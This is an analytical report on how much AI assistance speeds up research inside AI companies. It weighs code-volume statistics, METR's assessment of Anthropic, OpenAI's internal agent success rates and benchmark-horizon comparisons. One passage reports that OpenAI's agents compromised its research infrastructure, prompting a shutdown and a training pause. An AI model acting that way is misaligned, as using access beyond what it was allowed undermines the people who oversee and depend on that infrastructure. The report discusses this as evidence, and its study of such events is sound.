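For any σ, these two equations give the values of g and U that would produce eight times as much code:

| σ | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes from row to row because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough. The effects cancel this closely only when M is close to 7.4, so the result is partly luck. Assuming people spend their time where it helps research most,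 code output could at most double at σ = 0, so the eightfold increase rules out a strict bottleneck.

Kwa then allows for AI helping more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code. If coding time used to be split equally between the two, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding 23 times and high-stakes coding 2.8 times, and uplift would be 2.49x. For other plausible splits, uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x.

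The result depends on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa sets this at one half because that is roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. In the simplest version, uplift falls from 2.83 to 2 if the share was one third, and to 1.87 if it was 30%. But AI surely helps with some of the other work too, and a speedup of 1.3 times on that work would raise the estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

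It matters more whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. AI tends to write longer code for the same function. In METR's first trial, ten developers with tasks in both arms added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a central figure of 1.83, eight times as many lines amounts to 4.4 times as much code, and Kwa's estimate drops to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that the effect is much larger, because most new code was already AI-written in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level.

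A rough calculation supports Kwa on this point and suggests that wordiness affects the level of output much more than its recent growth. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the AI-written share of merged lines at about 50% in autumn 2025, and Anthropic put it at over 80% in May 2026. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, correcting for the extra length lowers the growth in output between late 2025 and spring 2026 from 3.2 times to about 2.6 times.

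Some of the extra code may also do little for research. METR's staff, for example, have made a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and have redone a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Kwa's model already assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before. But it also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, and they may write code because it has become fun. Some of the extra work is substantial, however. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

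Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2x was plausible but thought Kwa relied too heavily on one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it should be and about half of it is nearly worthless, there is only around 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x. Rush also questioned who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides by everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months, so the average depends on who joins, leaves or stops coding. If much of the growth is in product code, the average overstates how much research has sped up.

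More code can also slow down later work. The Financial Times describes data from Faros, a software development platform, on 22,000 developers. They were producing more code, but every later stage from review to release took longer, and production incidents were three times as common as among teams that used little AI. Code counts include both the lines that cause incidents and the lines that fix them. Anthropic's experience may be better. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by May 2026.

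Even if uplift were 2.83, Anthropic's models would improve less than 2.83 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55. Progress would then be 1.77 times as fast, and making it twice as fast would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5.

### From 8 times to 45 times

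Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26, 2026, and Anthropic amended it a week later. In the amended version, Anthropic reports that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic stresses that the figure measures the volume of code and not an equal gain in productivity, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026).

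Both figures are daily averages with the same baseline, since output per person was flat until the end of 2024. Together, they would mean that output rose 5.6-fold in a single quarter. It had grown 2.3-fold from the last quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026, and 1.4-fold in the next quarter. If it had kept growing at the average of those two rates, it would have reached about 14 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, less than a third of what the filing reports.

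Code output may really have jumped, because Claude Fable 5 came out in June and agents were doing more work unattended. But the two figures are also worded differently. The earlier one is code *merged*, divided by everyone who had merged any in the past year, while the later one is code *contributed*, divided by the number of engineers. If many people outside engineering now contribute code through Claude, the second method would give a much higher number. What counts as code also makes a big difference. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research found that Claude's share was about half of merged lines, but closer to 90% counting every useful script, even those run once and thrown away.

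The lines not attributed to Claude give another reason for caution. Claude wrote over 80% of the lines merged in May 2026, when output per engineer was eight times its 2024 level. The remaining lines, up to 20%, could therefore amount to 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, even though some employees hadn't written code by hand for months. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files and AI code that it failed to attribute. So the totals contain an unknown amount of material that nobody would call an engineer's work, and that amount may have changed between the two counts.

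Putting 45 into Kwa's formula in place of 8 would be a mistake. The simplest version gives an uplift of 6.7, but because 45 is far from 7.4, the result now depends heavily on σ. Uplift is 3.7 with σ = 0.5 and 12.2 with σ = 2. An uplift of 3.7 would also require AI to make coding about 550 times faster. We can't treat 45 as the next point in the series of 2.5, 5.8 and 8 without knowing how the two counts differ.

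### How fast each indicator rose

The table converts each indicator's growth into doublings. The last column shows how many times time horizons would have doubled over the same period at METR's 131-day rate.

| Indicator | Period | Change | Doublings | Horizon doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value uplift, METR's survey (recalled) | March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Time saved, DX (as a multiplier) | One quarter | 1.10 to 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
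| Median uplift, Anthropic's staff | Late 2025 to March 2026 | 2x to 4x | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Merged code per person, Anthropic | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 2.5x to 8x | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Uplift implied by that code (Kwa's simplest formula) | Q4 2025 to Q2 2026 | 1.6x to 2.8x | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Merged code per person, Anthropic | 2024 to Q2 2026 | 1x to 8x | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Contributed code per engineer, Anthropic | 2024 to Q3 2026 | 1x to 45x | 5.5 | 5.9 |

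Code volume comes closest to keeping pace with horizons, although merged code did so only from late 2025 on. Code volume is also the least direct measure of uplift. Kwa's formula converts code into research output by taking the square root of any increase, which removes about half of the doublings.

Of the table's estimates of uplift itself, only Anthropic's staff surveys rose as fast as horizons. All of that rise comes from the switch to the March poll, when the model, the respondents and the question all changed. METR's respondents, who answered one question about both years, recalled about a fifth of a doubling in value for each doubling of the horizon. Kwa's formula gives about 0.6 of a doubling. The central estimates from METR's two trials fall between these, at a third to a half.

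## Does work inside AI companies show the progress that benchmarks show?

Records from inside AI companies show rapid progress in 2026, but agents there start to fail on much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest. METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. At OpenAI, agents complete just under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while the best models have a benchmark horizon of about a working week. Estimating developer uplift from either figure requires further assumptions, because the Anthropic figure describes how fast models improve and the OpenAI figure describes agents working alone.

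### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

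Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though it accepts free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized Anthropic's redactions. These possible conflicts of interest matter more than usual because outsiders can't check most of the evidence, though none of them points to a particular error.

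The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate moves a lot with the method:

| Analysis | Pace of progress relative to the earlier pace |
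|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |

METR says the 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures understate how fast Anthropic was already improving, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

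Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors, which could reflect either a single jump followed by a return to the old pace or a lasting acceleration, which would be much more significant. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue for a single jump based on public models alone. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models count against that reading and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The unreleased models therefore make a real acceleration likely, but they don't settle how much of the rise was a jump.

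An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the faster period starts. It suggested that Mythos might simply be a larger model that used more computing power than the trend predicted, in which case progress could slow again. METR, which saw Anthropic's compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

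METR acknowledges that the index covers well-specified tasks, that the benchmarks behind it are close to saturation, and that its link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it published no calculation for this number. The public part of its argument is that training compute did not grow faster, so something else must have caused the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI explains most of the acceleration that continues today. Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but was not on this project and did not see the unredacted report.

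The 80% is a share of the extra progress. If Anthropic's models improve at 1.9 times the old pace, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, and it would account for 38% of all current progress. Researchers and computing power would still account for most of the rest. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

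Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

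The redacted evidence may be less decisive than its redaction makes it seem. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't trying to confirm an existing belief. Ryan Greenblatt, who made the estimate Kwa used for how research speed affects progress, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

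Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the unpublished version was only slightly under 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the unpublished version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

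METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, and also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, a threshold the company told investors it might soon meet. The estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the data can't show whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

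### Why faster models imply much faster researchers

Cotra explains why developer uplift should be larger than the speedup in model progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that use that power better. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic improvements, those have to speed up by more than overall progress does.

Let A be the acceleration in overall progress and s the share of earlier progress that came from better algorithms. Then

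required speedup of algorithmic progress = 1 + (A − 1) ÷ s

To double overall progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they account for half. These figures match the range Cotra considers reasonable.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, and the labor speedup must be the square of the algorithmic speedup. To allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra widens the range for the algorithmic speedup to 2 to 3 times, which gives a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times.

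The next table applies the same steps to METR's estimates, with s between one half and two-thirds, on the assumption that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Acceleration of model progress | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Implied uplift of research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

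METR's analyses differ by less than a factor of three, but the implied uplift ranges from 1.3 to 23. Including other companies' models roughly halves the implied uplift. The assessment therefore provides good evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but very little evidence of how much.

Cotra raises the estimate further because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for this. Now AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace, and after several months the necessary uplift may be around 10. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Their reports are weak support for the estimate, since it depends on a chain of assumptions and people are poor judges of their own speedup. Kwa uses a somewhat different exponent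 and calculates that an uplift of only about 3.5 is needed to double progress.

An uplift of 10 in this sense means that each researcher fits ten days of thinking, coding, reading and meetings into every day, which is different from having a team of ten. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration". Earlier in 2026, its essay on Mythos described it as very unlikely that Anthropic's AI provided even a fourfold acceleration. A trial that times software tasks measures something narrower, because it leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments or decisions.

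The pace of progress can also change when uplift does not. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Such a pause could slow the rise of an index of model ability even if AI helped each researcher as much as before.

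A speed multiplier also corresponds to the slope of a benchmark chart, not its height. If AI made research permanently twice as fast, with no diminishing returns, model ability would keep rising at a faster, steady pace while uplift stayed at 2x. So rising benchmark scores alone don't show that uplift is rising.

### What OpenAI and Google published about their own tasks

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI published data on the work its researchers give to agents. An AI classifier reads agent sessions, decides whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would take a person. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. On its charts of success over time, it also drops points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

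By this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks in several length ranges, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail at many shorter tasks when it works alone.

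Use of agents grew much faster than any plausible estimate of uplift. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Agent hours don't measure uplift, because an hour of agent time may produce a great deal or nothing useful. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

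A follow-up on November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) with the new subtitle "The jagged frontier", covers how unevenly agents perform. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the main results:

| Work given to agents at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours, without human help | 46% |
| Complex coding for inference (running trained models) | 25% |

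Success rates vary widely by kind of work, so the average depends on which tasks researchers give agents. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from checking training runs to complex inference coding, the average would fall by about five percentage points even if the agents were no worse.

Google released its data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes how the company built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the current version to October 13, 2026. The figures available for comparison are horizons that Naam calculated from both companies' data.

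### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Naam, who thinks the time horizon chart misleads people about real work, also argues that the gap is widening. Naam converts scores on the Epoch index into the horizons that METR's trend would predict, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model on September 1. Naam's central estimates of the 80% horizon for internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so the predicted horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's.

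Those two ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare the strongest model available with the models OpenAI and Google staff were using. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall by a factor of about four, to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also compares the internal data with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. These test the accuracy of the scenario's predictions, not whether benchmark results carry over to real work.

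Using an 80% success rate also widens the gap. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and Naam's figures imply that they succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks. If both figures describe the same agents, fitting METR's type of logistic curve to these points gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly 11 times the 80% horizon. On METR's own tasks, the 50% horizon is only four to six times as long. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold at 80% success to about 15-fold at 50%.

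One of the three objections Naam's article addresses is that the index may not be the right measure. Anthropic's version of the index has recently risen by 29 points a year, the figure dprkay uses. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. At METR's 131-day doubling time, each doubling of the horizon then corresponds to roughly 5.4 points, so the index would have to be wrong by about 27 points to explain a 33-fold gap. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, plus or minus 4.4 points, which would change the converted horizon by a factor of only 1.8. Ordinary error in the index can't explain the gap, though the conversion could be wrong in other ways for horizons that METR has never measured well.

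Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. It has not published comparable data, and Naam criticizes it for that. If Anthropic had the strongest model on September 1, its lead could explain much of the difference between the 133-fold and 33-fold gaps. That lead does not explain the 33-fold gap itself, because that comparison uses the benchmark ability of the models OpenAI had.

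The objection about impossible tasks does much more damage. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do as stated, for instance because a file is missing or the idea can't work. Benchmark designers remove such tasks. If a share u of real tasks is impossible, the agent's success rate on the rest has to be 0.8 ÷ (1 − u) for it to reach 80% overall. With a curve as steep as the one for METR's tasks, the effect on the horizon is

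| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |
| 20% | 1.8 | No task is short enough |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone would produce almost the whole gap at OpenAI. Nothing suggests the share is that high, and OpenAI may already have removed some impossible tasks by excluding uncertain outcomes. But the table shows how easily impossible tasks can distort an 80% horizon on real work, so the 50% horizon is a much safer basis for comparison.

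The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own software. OpenAI's classifier estimates the time "a human would take", which could mean a researcher who knows the company's systems well. If it does, this difference could account for a factor of five and a tenth of tasks being impossible for a factor of 2.2, which together would make an 11-fold gap. That would leave a factor of three to be explained by other ways real work is harder for AI, such as vague goals and results that no program can check.

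Naam is probably right that an agent with a benchmark horizon of several hours can't be trusted with several hours of a researcher's work. The claim that benchmarks overstate ability by a factor of 33 is much less well supported, because the matched comparison holds only the model constant, while the timing, grading and choice of tasks differ.

These figures are also a poor measure of uplift, because they cover only what agents do without help. A person who corrects an agent once and then gets a usable result may still save hours. OpenAI says this happens often on longer tasks.

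### Is the gap growing?

Naam's claim about growth bears more directly on whether uplift can keep pace with benchmarks. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If a fixed share of tasks were impossible, every horizon would be shorter by the same factor, but the growth rate would be unchanged as long as the curve kept its shape. A constant difference between insiders and newcomers wouldn't change the growth rate either. So the objections that weaken Naam's estimate of the gap don't explain why the gap would grow.

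Success rates on real work could understate progress if the tasks have become harder. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been handing over higher-level and longer work as agents improve. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this, but two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers give each new model harder two-hour tasks than the last one, success rates will rise less than the models' ability. Task selection also affected METR's uplift trial, where developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment.

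Four months is also a short period. At METR's 131-day doubling time, horizons would have grown 1.9-fold. On the flatter curve that fits OpenAI's figures, that growth would raise the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks by only about nine percentage points. If a tenth of the work shifted toward inference coding, that would hide more than half of the gain. Slower growth on real tasks is plausible, but establishing it would require a fixed set of tasks, or at least a longer series for each kind of work.

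### Two models with the same benchmark score

Epoch AI avoided several of these problems in November 2026 by giving six models the same tasks from its own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

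Both models faced the same tasks and standard, so researchers' choice of easier or harder work can't explain the difference. An index score evidently leaves out something that matters at work. The result also lends some support to METR's second interpretation of its 1.4 estimate, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, and gives a reason to expect Naam's ratio to differ between companies. But the tasks came from one employer, and a different set might favor GPT-6.2 Astra.

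Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, but no model reached the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness would matter for uplift even if everything else improved, because users would still have to check the output of a model that can't recognize better work.
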